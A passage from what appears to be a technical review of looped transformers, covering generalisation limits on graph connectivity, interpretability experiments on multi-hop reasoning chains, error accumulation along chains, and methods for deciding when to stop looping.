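Beyond this point the model may begin to label unconnected pairs as connected. If δ is above zero, it eventually labels every pair as connected, because H approaches E for any graph. The range of useful loops has no upper end for a connected test graph, which has no unconnected pairs to mislabel.

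These limits hold for a fully trained model and a test graph with the same number of vertices as the training graphs. They are sufficient conditions, so the model may also succeed outside them. For a given training distribution, raising K never narrows the guaranteed range, because δ shrinks and γ moves closer to 1.

A further theorem compares the training depth K with H, the hardness of the hardest training graph. As H grows, a single loop count chosen from the training data alone can exceed K by an amount proportional to H·3^(K−H) and still solve every test graph whose hardness is below that count. The theorem requires that H·3^(K−H) grow without limit and that the slowest-spreading pattern in the training graphs account for both their hardness and the remaining error. Another version allows for rare harder training graphs and can guarantee more extra loops when those graphs are rarer.

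### Tests on paths and random graphs

In one experiment, Yang, Huang and colleagues trained the block with three loops on eight separate 4-vertex paths, then tested it on two separate 16-vertex paths, which also contain 32 vertices in total. With six loops, it classified every pair correctly. They report failures with fewer and with more loops, but their formulas imply that six is not the only number that works.

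For these training graphs, δ/κ is about 0.0002 and γ is about 0.99998. With a threshold of 0.5, the proven limits are 5.46 and 10.71, so success is certain from six to ten loops. Exact calculation shows that five loops also work, because the two ends of a 16-vertex path score 0.09 after four loops and 0.68 after five. Unconnected pairs score 0.25 after ten loops and 0.64 after eleven, so eleven loops are too many. Accuracy therefore changes abruptly at both ends of the range.

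In the random-graph test, Yang, Huang and colleagues trained models with K = 2, 3 and 4 on 8,192 graphs of 128 vertices, in which each vertex had 0.8 neighbours on average. They tested each model with up to 32 loops on 512 new graphs at each of three densities, up to three neighbours per vertex. For every K, the share of graphs solved completely first rose with the number of loops and then fell, and the useful range was wider at higher K. The models also succeeded at some loop counts outside the proven range.

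Training on harder graphs can shorten the range if K stays the same. In a test with 8,192 vertices, models trained with five loops on paths of 13, 21, 34, 56 and 93 vertices solved test paths of up to 1,000, 96, 56, 31 and 32 vertices, respectively. The last two couldn't reliably solve paths as long as those they were trained on. Longer training paths leave a larger error after five loops, which pushes γ further below 1. With eight loops instead of five, the model trained on 56-vertex paths solved every length tested, up to 4,096. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each model's loop count using the test results.

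Training with more loops doesn't always help in practice, because a high K can make training stall. If γ starts at 0.96, the weight on the graph is about 0.2 after four loops but less than a millionth after six, which leaves almost no gradient. With gradient descent from roughly this starting value, models with up to four loops converged, while those with six or eight barely improved at any learning rate tried. In a related test with another optimiser, starting γ at about 0.999 made training with many loops workable, but the model could already solve harder graphs before any training.

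### How a smooth drift produces a cliff

Suppose, using invented numbers, a model trained at K = 3 has δ/κ = 0.5, far more unfinished propagation than in the 4-vertex experiment. Then γ is about 0.969. The test graph has two groups of 16 vertices, with an edge between every pair inside a group and none between the groups. The threshold is 0.5.

| Loops | Weight on the graph | Score of connected pairs | Score of unconnected pairs | Exact-match accuracy |
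|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0 |

Exact-match accuracy counts a graph as solved only if every pair is right. It falls from 1 to 0 between the third and fourth loops because all 256 unconnected pairs have the same score and cross the threshold together. The upper-end formula gives 3.89, just short of the fourth loop.

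Accuracy drops suddenly at the fourth loop because the unconnected score crosses the yes-or-no threshold of 0.5. The same formula, with the same γ, describes the state at every loop, and the weight on the graph was already falling before accuracy changed. If the loop count could vary continuously, the score would rise smoothly through the threshold. The sudden drop is therefore weak evidence that the fourth loop works differently from the third.

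Exact-match accuracy makes the drop look sharper than per-pair accuracy does. After four loops the model still classifies the 240 connected pairs correctly, so its accuracy over all 496 pairs falls to 48%, while its exact-match accuracy falls to 0. The drop also depends on the graph's structure. In a 32-vertex graph with components of different sizes, two 4-vertex groups would score only about 0.24 against each other after four loops, so false connections between them would appear later than those between the large groups. Per-pair accuracy would then decline in stages, while exact-match accuracy would still drop at the first error. Averaging over many graphs with different limits can turn these sudden drops into a gradual decline.

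### What the simplifications leave out

The model has no softmax in its attention, no residual connection (the path that adds a layer's input to its output) and no feed-forward network. The missing softmax probably doesn't cause the drift. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied softmax attention without residual connections or feed-forward networks and proved that, if the weights are small enough, all token vectors become identical extremely quickly as layers are added. Their bound on the remaining differences after L layers contains the exponent (3^L − 1)/2, which also governs q.

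Residual connections matter more. Dong and colleagues found that they prevent this collapse in practice. Cirrincione (2026) proved in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* that adding attention's output to its input restores at least one independent direction for almost every input whose token vectors have lost some. But keeping independent directions doesn't guarantee correct answers. In the worked example, the state keeps all of them at every finite loop count, yet the answer for every unconnected pair is wrong from the fourth loop on.

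Even a very simple looped transformer need not have a finite range of useful loops. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) analyses a linear-attention model with a residual connection that had to find the direction in which a set of data points is most spread out. Wu, Zhang and Cao proved that training leads the model towards the power method, a standard algorithm that repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by a matrix built from the data and rescales the result. Further loops of that algorithm only bring the vector closer to the answer. One important difference from the connectivity model, which overwrites its only copy of the graph, is that the data points pass through every loop unchanged. This fits Labovich's finding that loops without input re-injection can depend only weakly on the input once they settle.

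More realistic models can still lose answers in other ways. The sudoku model tested by Li and colleagues has residual connections as well as input re-injection. Within five updates of solving a puzzle, the change in its state per update fell to 3% of the state's size, then rose back to 10%. The model began losing solutions after nine updates. Its state nearly settled before moving away again, whereas the connectivity model's state drifted steadily.

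The symmetric starting weights look like a fairly mild assumption. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a related simplified transformer from random weights, and the trained weights came close to a similar two-part form. One part followed the graph's edges, while the other guessed connectivity from how many neighbours each vertex had. They proved that L layers of this model can handle distances up to 3^L, and measured the same limit in an ordinary two-layer transformer. Training on graphs beyond that limit strengthened the guessing part, much as a large δ strengthens the uniform part.

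They also found that training graphs can be too easy. A one-layer model can handle distances up to 3, but it failed to generalise to distance 3 when trained only on graphs with shorter distances. The single-ratio theory can't represent this failure, because easier training graphs only move γ closer to 1. The theory may also underestimate how hard disconnected paths are for ordinary transformers. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on grid graphs but struggled to generalise on graphs made of separate chains.

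## How a multi-step computation breaks down inside a looped transformer

The connectivity model applies one formula to the whole graph on every loop, so it has no separate intermediate answers to check. In a chain of facts, however, each hop leads to a known entity that an experimenter can look for in the hidden states. Jia Liang, Xi Jin and Liangming Pan did this in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, mainly on knowledge-graph chains like those of Kohli and colleagues, where every relation is a permutation of the entities. They trained their models on chains of up to 11 hops and computed the loss only on the final answer.

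The study compared two designs, each with three shared layers. The matched-depth model receives the input again on every loop and runs one loop per hop plus one more. It gives its answer at an end marker placed after the last relation. The sampled-depth model follows the design of Kohli and colleagues. It does not receive the input again, and in training it runs a random number of loops from two to eight. It gives its answer at a blank position after the last relation. The designs also differ in normalisation and other details, so the comparison can't show which feature leads to which procedure.

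To find an intermediate value, the team applied the model's output head to a hidden state partway through the run. The value is readable if the head ranks the correct entity first. But a state can contain a value that no later step uses, so they also ran the model on one chain, replaced a hidden state with one from a second chain, and let the model continue. If that state supplies the running value, the model should continue from the second chain's entity.

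### Two learned procedures

The matched-depth model keeps its running value at the end marker. On loop k, the marker attends to the kth relation and applies it to the current entity:

e(k) = r(k)(e(k−1))

Here e(k) is the entity after k hops and r(k) is the kth relation. On 14-hop chains, the correct entity was always readable at the end marker and almost never at the relation positions.

Swaps at the end marker confirmed that the model uses this value. In 19-hop chains, the model's next output was the result of applying the first chain's relation to the second chain's entity in 100% of cases at the 5th hop, 93.8% at the 11th, and 95.2% at the 14th, which is beyond the training range.

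The model must also track its place in the chain, which it does through the states at the relation positions. Liang, Jin and Pan replaced the state of a relation that was due for use with the state it would normally have two loops later. The model then skipped that relation and applied the following one. At the 14th hop, this cut accuracy from 93.8% to 9.4%.

They next took the difference between a relation's state when it is due to be used and its state two loops later, and averaged it over only the 5th to 11th positions. Adding this one vector to the later state brought accuracy at the 14th hop back to 93.8%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 9.4%. The model seems to mark each relation as used in much the same way at every position, which helps explain how it can continue past the 11th hop.

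In the sampled-depth model, the running value moves from one position to the next. At the position of the kth relation, the model combines that relation with the entity from the previous position to get the entity after k hops. The running value advances by one or two positions per loop. On 14-hop chains, the correct entities for the 12th and 13th hops still reached average probabilities of 0.90 to 0.92.

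Swapping in the second chain's state at the fifth position changed the final answer to that chain's answer in 73.4% of cases. A swap at the 12th position made the second chain's entity the top choice at the 13th in 56% of cases. The swap itself causes some of the failures. When the inserted state held the correct entity but came from a chain with a different beginning, the probability of the correct next entity still fell from 0.745 to 0.344. It fell to 0.038 when the inserted state held a different entity. The next step therefore depends on both the entity and something else in the state.

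*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner result within the training length. Each prompt defines a small machine by a table listing the next state and output for every combination of state and input symbol. The model must follow the machine through 32 symbols in 32 loops. Replacing the hidden state at the eighth position, on the eighth loop, with the one from a run on another input made all 24 later positions follow that other run exactly. This happened for all 237 pairs of inputs whose continuations differed, in each of ten models, when the team read each position on the loop where its answer first appears.

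The speed of such a moving front depends on how many loops the model was trained with. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers to compute the running product of a sequence of permutations. The models solved about one position per loop when trained with as many loops as positions, two with half as many loops, and four with a quarter as many, which in each case was just fast enough to finish the sequence.

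### When a readable value stops being usable

In the sampled-depth model, an entity can stay readable at its position long after the next step could have used it. Liang, Jin and Pan saved the state at the second position when its entity first became readable (the "fresh" state) and again five loops later (the "aged" state). They inserted each state further along the chain, at the position the front had just reached, and held it there for one loop.

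If the model can use the inserted entity, the next position should show the result of applying that position's relation to the entity. The next-step score is the average probability of that result at the remaining loop where the average is highest. With the state inserted at the fifth position, the score was 0.650 for the fresh state and 0.038 for the aged one, even though the aged state still gave the correct entity 96.9% of the time.

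Adding the average difference between fresh and aged states to the aged state raised its score to 0.698. Subtracting the same vector from the fresh state lowered its score to 0.031. The table shows the results of inserting the same three kinds of state at later positions without recalculating the vector.

| Position of the inserted state | Fresh | Aged | Aged, with the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
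| 5 | 0.650 | 0.038 | 0.698 |
| 8 | 0.614 | 0.015 | 0.636 |
| 11 | 0.551 | 0.005 | 0.666 |
| 12 | 0.336 | 0.016 | 0.555 |
| 14 | 0.111 | 0.009 | 0.217 |
| 16 | 0.057 | 0.029 | 0.115 |

The vector helps at every position, including those where the next hop is beyond the training range. But even the adjusted state works poorly by the 16th position, so ageing can't be the model's only limitation.

Earlier loops also have to prepare the receiving position. Resetting it to its state from before the first loop cut the score for a fresh entity from 0.650 to 0.057, even though the relation could still be identified almost perfectly from the receiving state.

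Two more sampled-depth models showed the same pattern, but only one showed as clear a difference between being able to read the value and being able to use it. In that model, the aged state gave the correct entity every time, while the next-step score fell from 0.612 to 0.050. In the other, the aged state gave the correct entity only 65.6% of the time, so ageing had also damaged the value itself. Fresh and aged states differ in length as well as direction, so the added vector may be correcting several things at once.

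Zhou and colleagues independently found a similar effect. On the 20th loop, they inserted a state from another run at the 16th position and reset the 17th position to its own state from four loops earlier, so that it would be ready to receive input from the 16th. When the inserted state had been saved on the 16th loop, the 17th position followed the other run in 94.6% of pairs. When it had been saved on the 20th loop, the figure was 26.3%, almost the same as with the reset alone (26.2%), even though the state's value was readable in every pair.

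Their models also show that a looped transformer can compute the right answer and then lose it in later loops. When the training loss covered only the last position, accuracy was 100% at the trained 32 loops, 61% at 33 and 22% at 64. Scoring every position raised accuracy at 64 loops to 94%, and scoring one randomly chosen position per example raised it to 99.8%. All these models used re-injection, so the difference came from which positions were scored in training. The choice of scored positions may also explain why re-injection was enough on prefix sums.

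Progressive loss did not help in this setting. Two of the three models trained with a version of it never learned the task properly, and the third learned it but fell to 27% by loop 96. A control with the same random loop counts, but with gradients flowing through all the loops, kept 97.9% at 64 loops, so the random loop counts seem to have been the useful part.

Even in models that keep their answers, a position needs to keep updating after its answer first appears. When Zhou and colleagues froze each position as soon as its answer appeared, accuracy on the last position fell from 100% to about 4% in one group of models and 6% in another. Freezing two to four loops later barely reduced accuracy. The maze network that Bansal and colleagues had trained to avoid overthinking solved none of 32 mazes with immediate freezing and all of them with a delay of four loops.

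Zhou and colleagues conclude that a state becomes reusable a few loops after its answer appears. But their swaps suggest another explanation. A state four loops old had almost no influence on the next position, so freezing it may no longer matter because the neighbouring positions have already received the information they use. Their experiments don't rule out either explanation.

Larger language models show signs of the same gap. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tracked concepts that Ouro and Huginn had inferred but not written, such as Italy in a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country. Ouro rebuilds such a concept on every loop, so an edit to it must continue through all the remaining loops to work. In Huginn, edits work only within a window of about two loops, and the concept persists because the model keeps recomputing it from the re-injected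 question. Finding a concept in an early loop therefore doesn't show that later loops depend on that copy.

### What fails on longer chains

The matched-depth model answered 100% of 11-hop chains correctly, 70.3% of 19-hop chains and 1.6% of 29-hop chains, although it always had enough loops to apply every relation. To locate the fault, Liang, Jin and Pan paired each 29-hop chain with a shorter chain made from its first 19 hops. Relation positions can attend only to earlier positions, so the shared relations have the same states in both runs. The end marker comes last and attends to every position, so only its state can differ over the shared hops.

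At each hop from the 12th to the 19th, they replaced the long run's end-marker state with the short run's, ran one loop and checked the entity. Average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 83.6%, close to the short runs' 84.0%. The end marker's attention to the correct relation also rose, from 0.06 to 0.43.

The main fault is therefore in the running state at the end marker. The team describes it as a loss of usability, but most of the long runs had probably already lost the correct entity by the 12th hop, which is a simpler problem. The swap restores that entity along with everything else in the state, so it can't distinguish between the two.

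At greater depth, the model also begins to lose the distinction between a relation that is due and one it has already used. The difference between the two stays at about 28 (in the units of the hidden state) up to the 15th position, then falls to 16 by the 21st and 9 by the 23rd.

The sampled-depth model weakens more gradually. On 29-hop chains, the average peak probability of the correct entity fell from 0.98 at the 5th hop to 0.71 at the 16th. When the peak probability was still high at the 16th hop, the average peak for the next entity was 0.78, compared with 1.00 when it was high at the 5th hop. A high probability at one hop is therefore not enough to keep the next hop reliable.

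Extra loops didn't fix this. On 19-hop chains, accuracy peaked at 40.6% with 15 loops and fell to 23.4% with 30. A brief disturbance can also do lasting damage. Giving one position its own state from one loop later, for a single loop, reduced the highest average probability of the next entity from 0.777 to 0.040, and the probability never recovered in the remaining loops.

### How errors add up along a chain

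Let h(k) be the probability that the model gets hop k wrong, given that all the earlier hops were right. The chance of getting the first hop right is 1 − h(1), the chance of then getting the second right is 1 − h(2), and so on. The probability that the first K hops are all correct is therefore

S(K) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(K))

The formula doesn't require the errors to be independent, because each h(k) is already conditional on the earlier hops having succeeded. If the risk is the same at every hop, the formula reduces to (1 − h)^K, as with the errors in Ouro's long solutions. With a constant 2% risk, 78% of chains are intact after 12 hops, 55% after 30 and 13% after 100.

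Under these conditions, a small drop in the error rate per step lets a model complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate. For a 50% success rate, the limit is about 34 steps if the risk of error at each step is 2%, and about 69 if it is 1%. The study also found that real language models don't fit these assumptions, because their accuracy per step changes during a task and they sometimes correct mistakes.

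The matched-depth model doesn't have a constant risk either. If it did, its 70.3% accuracy on 19-hop chains would imply a risk of about 1.8% per hop, and it should solve 82% of 11-hop chains and 58% of 29-hop chains. It actually solved 100% and 1.6%. A risk that grows with depth could produce this drop. For example, if the risk were 2% per hop up to the 11th hop and then rose by one percentage point per hop, only 7% of chains would be intact after 30 hops, compared with 55% at a constant 2%.

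Besides depth, the length of the input must raise the risk of error, even at early hops. In a separate set of 64 chains with 29 hops each, every chain went wrong, on average at about the eighth hop, although the model handles eight hops perfectly when the input is short.

S(K) is the probability that every step is right, which is close to final accuracy only if the model rarely recovers from an error. The matched-depth model meets this condition. Of 64 chains with 19 hops, 43 had no error in the first 18 hops, and 41 of those ended with the correct answer. Only one of the other 21 did. On the 29-hop chains, the model returned to a correct entity after its first error in 22 of 64 cases, but it never stayed correct up to the last hop.

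When the model makes an error, it usually seems to lose the running value rather than replace it with one wrong entity. After the first error, it produced the entity that the next relation would give from its wrong answer in only two of 85 cases. On the 29-hop chains, its top choice at the first error had an average probability of only about 0.035. By contrast, some of the Rule 30 models went on applying the rule correctly to a damaged row.

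Some looped models can repair errors in values they have already computed and stored. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted these values, only 2% of the damage remained in one type of model, but 95% to 99% remained in three others. All four types were trained with a score at every position, so that kind of training doesn't guarantee repair.

Even modest recovery changes the arithmetic. Suppose that a wrong value returns to the correct one with probability r at each step, and a correct value goes wrong with probability h. The share of correct values then settles at

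r / (r + h)

With h at 2% and an invented r of 10%, this is 83%, however long the chain is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a related model for errors made by language-model agents and also finds that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate.

### Tasks that let a model skip steps

On some tasks, a model can get the answer right without knowing every intermediate value, because later steps make the differences between those values irrelevant. One of the tasks that Liang, Jin and Pan used starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by a given number x and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by M:

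s(k) = s(k−1)·x(k) + 1 (mod M)

Suppose M is 50 and the next two multipliers are 10 and 5. A current value s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 50, whatever the value of s. A model can therefore compute the remainder after these two steps without using anything that came before them.

More generally, let G be the combined effect of the remaining operations. Two intermediate values u and v are interchangeable if G(u) = G(v). A task is compressible if some different intermediate values are interchangeable.

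Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, developed this idea to explain results for the continuous-thought model CODI. They proved that a single step merges values in groups of d, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and M. If M is prime and x is not a multiple of M, d is 1 and no values merge.

For M = 50, with each multiplier equally likely to be any number from 1 to 49, only about 41% of steps preserve every distinction between values. The chance that the last k steps all do so is 0.41^k, or about 1% for five steps. The merging also accumulates, so the last 12 steps erase the earlier value completely about 70% of the time, and the last 20 about 91% of the time. A longer chain may therefore be little harder for the model than a short one.

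The flawed dataset of Kohli and colleagues, where the last few relations were often enough to determine the answer, had the same weakness. Merging also makes errors less harmful, because a wrong intermediate value can still lead to the correct answer without being corrected. In a chain of permutations, a wrong entity can never lead to the right answer if the model applies the remaining relations correctly. The survival formula therefore predicts final accuracy best for tasks that aren't compressible.

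In tests by Liang, Jin and Pan, the matched-depth model extrapolated to longer chains for all five composite values of M but only one of the three primes. The sampled-depth model did so for four of the composites and none of the primes. With M = 50, the matched-depth model gave correct answers on longer chains even though most of the early intermediate values were hard to read until near the end.

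Compressibility doesn't explain every result. On a task that requires applying functions from a fixed list to a small set of states, the sampled-depth model extrapolated with 8 functions but failed with 16. This happened both when all the functions kept different states distinct and when only about half were guaranteed to.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model computed step by step, even on incompressible tasks. Permutations can be combined in groups, since a·b·c·d = (a·b)·(c·d). *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes transformers that combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. Zhang and colleagues found that their looped models moved along the sequence instead, but this doesn't show that looped models can't learn to combine permutations in groups.

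*Inside the Loop* (2026) reports a looped model that followed eight hops through a permutation and reached the right answer, although the entities for hops 2 to 7 never became readable. The model may have skipped those steps, or stored their results in a form that the reading method couldn't detect. A training method in *PAR* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by tying each loop to a decodable intermediate answer. An experimenter would still have to swap the loops' states between runs to find out whether later loops use them.

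## Deciding when to stop looping

Some of Zhou and colleagues' models found the right answer and then lost it as they kept looping. Such a model is still useful if it is stopped in time, but the model or its operator must be able to find the useful range of loop counts without knowing the answers.

### The step chosen in advance and the best step

Fixed-step accuracy is a model's score at a loop count chosen before the test. Best-step accuracy counts a question as solved if the model gets it right at any loop count in the range searched, so computing it requires the correct answers.

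Suppose a model solves half of its questions only at loops 1 to 4 and the other half only at loops 5 to 8. Its fixed-step accuracy is 50% at four loops, 50% at eight and 0% at twelve. Its best-step accuracy over twelve loops is 100%, because that measure counts a question as solved if the model gets it right at any loop. Searching more loops can never lower best-step accuracy, so a curve of it can't show overthinking.

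Best-step accuracy can also reward guessing. If a model guesses afresh on a yes-or-no question at each of five loops, at least one guess will be right 97% of the time. Guessing hardly affects the score when the answer is a long binary number, which a model is very unlikely to hit by chance.

The two measures can differ widely. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* includes a task called Unique Set, where the model lists the distinct symbols in a sequence in order of first appearance. On sequences longer than those in training, models trained with 20 loops had a best-step accuracy of 66.1%, but they scored 24.4% when they stopped after 20 loops.

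### Stopping when the output settles

One simple rule stops the loop when another pass barely changes the model's predictions. Geiping and colleagues used such a rule with Huginn. As Kohli and colleagues describe it, the model halts when

KL(p(t) ‖ p(t−1)) < ε

where p(t) is the probability distribution over possible outputs after t loops. The KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p·log(p/q), is zero when the two distributions are identical.

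On their chains of facts, Kohli and colleagues found that this rule often stopped the model too early. The output can stay almost the same because the model has finished or because nothing useful has reached the answer position yet. If the model spread its probability evenly over all 200 entities at both the second and third loops, the divergence between those outputs would be zero and the rule would stop the model at the third loop.

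To address this, they also required confidence. The model halts only when the divergence is below 0.01 and the entropy, H(p) = −Σ p·log p, is below 3.00. With natural logarithms, an even spread over 200 entities has an entropy of 5.3, so the loop would continue. The limit is fairly loose, since an even spread over 20 entities has an entropy of about 3.0. The number of loops still followed chain length more closely than with the KL rule alone, and overall accuracy was better.

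The combined rule can still stop too early if the model settles confidently on a wrong answer. It can also stop too late if the model never becomes confident about a hard question, because the model then runs for the maximum number of loops, possibly well past the loop where the correct answer had its largest lead.

An operator can instead look for the best loop to stop at using a second task whose answers are known. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for image recognition in *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*. They rotated each image by one of four angles and trained small recurrent networks, with 30 loops, to identify the angle as well as classify the image. At test time they ran up to 100 loops on distorted images and used the classifications from the loop with the highest rotation accuracy.

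This method works only if accuracy on the two tasks peaks at about the same loop. It also picks one loop count for each test set, so it can't give hard images in a set more loops than easy ones. For a language model solving mathematics problems, it isn't obvious what the second task would be.

### Ouro's exit gate

Ouro has a small trained layer, the exit gate, that estimates after each loop the probability λ(t) of stopping there, given that the model hasn't stopped already. The total probability of having stopped by loop n is

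C(n) = 1 − (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(n))

and the model stops at the first loop where C(n) reaches a threshold q. If the gate's first three outputs were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, for example, C would be 0.10, 0.37 and 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 would stop the model at the third loop, and a threshold of 0.3 at the second. At the fourth loop C is set to 1, so the model always stops there.

Zhu and colleagues first trained the gate together with the language model, weighting each loop's prediction loss by the probability of stopping there. With this weighting alone, the gate shifts probability to later loops because their losses are lower. Those loops then get more training, which lowers their losses further, until the model always uses the last loop. Adding a bonus for spreading the stopping probability over several loops prevents this.

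They then froze the language model and trained the gate on how much each loop had helped. For each token, the target probability of continuing was

w = σ(50·(I − 0.005)), with I = max(0, previous loss − current loss)

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because I can't be negative, a loop that makes the prediction worse gets the same target as one that changes nothing. That target is about 0.44, so the gate never gets a strong signal to stop. It learns to recognise shrinking gains more than actual harm. It also judges one loop at a time, so it may stop just before a loop that would have helped.

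On MMLU, always running four loops gives about 67%. The gate with the additional training reached 66% using 2.5 loops on average, compared with about 64% without that training. A simpler rule, which stops when the hidden state changes by less than a set distance, came within one or two points of the fully trained gate. These results don't show whether the gate could stop before Ouro's long solutions deteriorate, which happens beyond four loops, because the gate can only stop within the first four.

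### Learning to stop on binary addition

*Stabilizing Extrapolation* used stopping to change what the model learns as well as when it answers. The researchers trained each looped transformer design 32 times to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, then tested it on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. With a fixed loop count, results on the longer numbers differed greatly between runs, even when the runs shared the same starting weights or the same order of training examples.

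Their learned method, RL-Halting, works as follows for each training example:

1. Run 20 loops. After each one, average the hidden state over all positions and pass it through a single layer to get the probability of stopping there.
2. Draw a stopping loop at random from the resulting distribution.
3. Compute the prediction loss at that loop only, and use it to update the transformer.
4. Make that stopping loop more likely if its loss was lower than the recent average, and less likely if it was higher. Add a small bonus for keeping the choice random.

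The fourth step changes only the stopping layer. At test time, the model uses the single most probable loop out of the first 30.

The table compares this method with three simpler training schedules. For the last column, we average each run's best-step accuracy over all the longer lengths, then take the standard deviation across runs.

| Loops in training | Best-step accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the method's own stopping rule (%) | Spread between runs (points) |
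|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 7.4 |
| Equal to the number of digits | 22.1 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Number of digits, plus or minus up to 5 | 30.9 | 29.6 | 5.9 |
| RL-Halting | 45.0 | 39.2 | 2.7 |

Randomly varying the loop count by up to five during training nearly closed the gap between the first two columns, so the exact stopping point mattered much less. Averaging the loss over all the neighbouring loop counts in every update, instead of varying the count randomly, reduced the spread to 3.9 points, although best-step accuracy was slightly lower, at 27.6%. The benefit therefore seems to come from training the model to give the right answer at several neighbouring depths, rather than from randomness itself.

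RL-Halting needed some randomness. Without the bonus in the fourth step, the model almost always stopped at the same small number of loops, and best-step accuracy fell to 12.5%. With a bonus 100 times larger than usual, best-step accuracy was 31.4%. An older approach, which trains on every loop in proportion to its stopping probability, averaged 29.4% with a spread of 15.1 points. Its choice of when to stop often became nearly deterministic, perhaps because loops that were slightly favoured early on received more training and so became more favoured.

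Bad stopping explains only part of the gap between the two accuracy columns. For 60-digit numbers, the best-step search covers 62 loops, while RL-Halting can use at most 30. The models trained with 20 loops always stop at 20, so some of their failures may come from running too few loops.

RL-Halting also gave the best results on Unique Set and on a task with nested brackets. On copying a sequence, it made the models more consistent, but at a worse way of copying. The spread was 2.7 points, compared with 13.2 when loops were matched to length, but RL-Halting scored only 41.3% with its own stopping rule, while the schedule that varied the loop count by up to five scored 54.4%.

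### Choosing the number of loops for each token

A language model can also choose a different number of loops for every token it writes. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) starts by measuring how much this could help. The paper fine-tunes Qwen3-1.7B to run two loops in the style of Ouro. The second loop barely changed the loss on 52% of tokens and raised it on another 22%, so only about a quarter clearly benefited.

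Their own model, TaH2, has a small network called a decider that estimates whether another loop would help each token. During training, a token that stops still runs one more loop so the researchers can measure what it would have gained. The decider learns to continue for the tokens with the largest gains, which together make up 99% of the total, and to stop for the rest. Unlike Ouro's gate, it learns more strongly from loops that do real harm than from those that change little. The researchers train the decider together with the language model, so the model adapts to stopping early.

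They also changed the maximum number of loops after training. The table gives average accuracy on the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026.

| Maximum in training | Maximum at test | Accuracy (%) | Average loops per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 15.5 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 4 | 15.8 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 4 | 13.4 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 8 | 16.2 | 2.22 |
| 8 | 12 | 16.2 | 2.72 |

Raising the maximum from 8 to 12 loops neither helped nor hurt accuracy, but tokens used about half a loop more on average. The decider therefore stops somewhat too late outside its training range. This is a much milder test than running Ouro for eight loops, because tokens averaged only 2.72 loops and most stopped long before the twelfth. TaH2's final prediction is also a weighted average over all the loops a token ran, which limits how much a late loop can hurt it.

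Lowering the maximum was more harmful. The model trained with up to eight loops lost almost three points when limited to four. At that limit, it scored 2.4 points lower than the model trained with a maximum of four, though both used about 1.5 loops per token. A few tokens may depend heavily on their later loops, or the weights may have adapted to having those loops available.

### Learning how many continuous thoughts to use

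Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, applied reinforcement learning to the number of continuous thoughts. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on school arithmetic using the CODI method and added a layer that decides after each thought whether to continue. The model then answered each question several times, earning a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A correct answer of length l also received a small adjustment proportional to

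(l − average length) / (longest − shortest)

where all three lengths come from the correct answers to the same question. If every attempt was right, the adjustment favoured shorter reasoning, and if some were wrong, it favoured longer reasoning. The reward for being short was a thousand times smaller than the reward for being long, yet the model mostly learned to be short. This is probably because the training method rescales rewards within each group of attempts. When every answer is correct, length is the only difference left, so even a tiny adjustment counts.

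One model went from always using six thoughts to using an average of 1.8, while its accuracy went from 49.7% to 50.1%. Another model, first trained with more thoughts for problems that needed more written steps, went from an average of 8.3 thoughts to 1.9, and its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.1%. It had learned to stop too early on some questions. Both models still scored far above the 26.5% of a model trained to answer directly.

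Reinforcement learning updated the language model as well as the stopping decision, so these results don't show that the original model needed only two of its six thoughts. Neither model ever exceeded the maximum number of thoughts it had used before reinforcement learning, so the experiments didn't test whether more thoughts would let the models solve harder problems.

### Errors that stopping cannot repair

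No rule that picks its answer from one of the loops searched can exceed best-step accuracy. On the long additions, best-step accuracy was 45.0% even for RL-Halting, so in more than half the cases none of those loops gave the correct sum. Chen's graph model is a simpler example, since its accuracy on ten-hop paths stayed at chance at every loop count tested.

Combining the predictions of several loops, as TaH2 does, can occasionally exceed this limit. Suppose one loop gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to answers A, B and C, and the next gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. B is not the most likely answer in either loop, but it has the highest average probability. Combining predictions works only if the model gives the right answer substantial probability at some point.

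Otherwise, the computation itself has to improve, for example through the stability training that keeps states from drifting. RL-Halting also improves the computation somewhat, because where it stops looping determines which depths the transformer trains at. It solved 39.2% of the long additions with its own stopping rule. The models trained with 20 loops would have solved only 34.2%, even if someone who knew the answers had picked the best loop for each problem.

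## Adding and removing continuous thoughts

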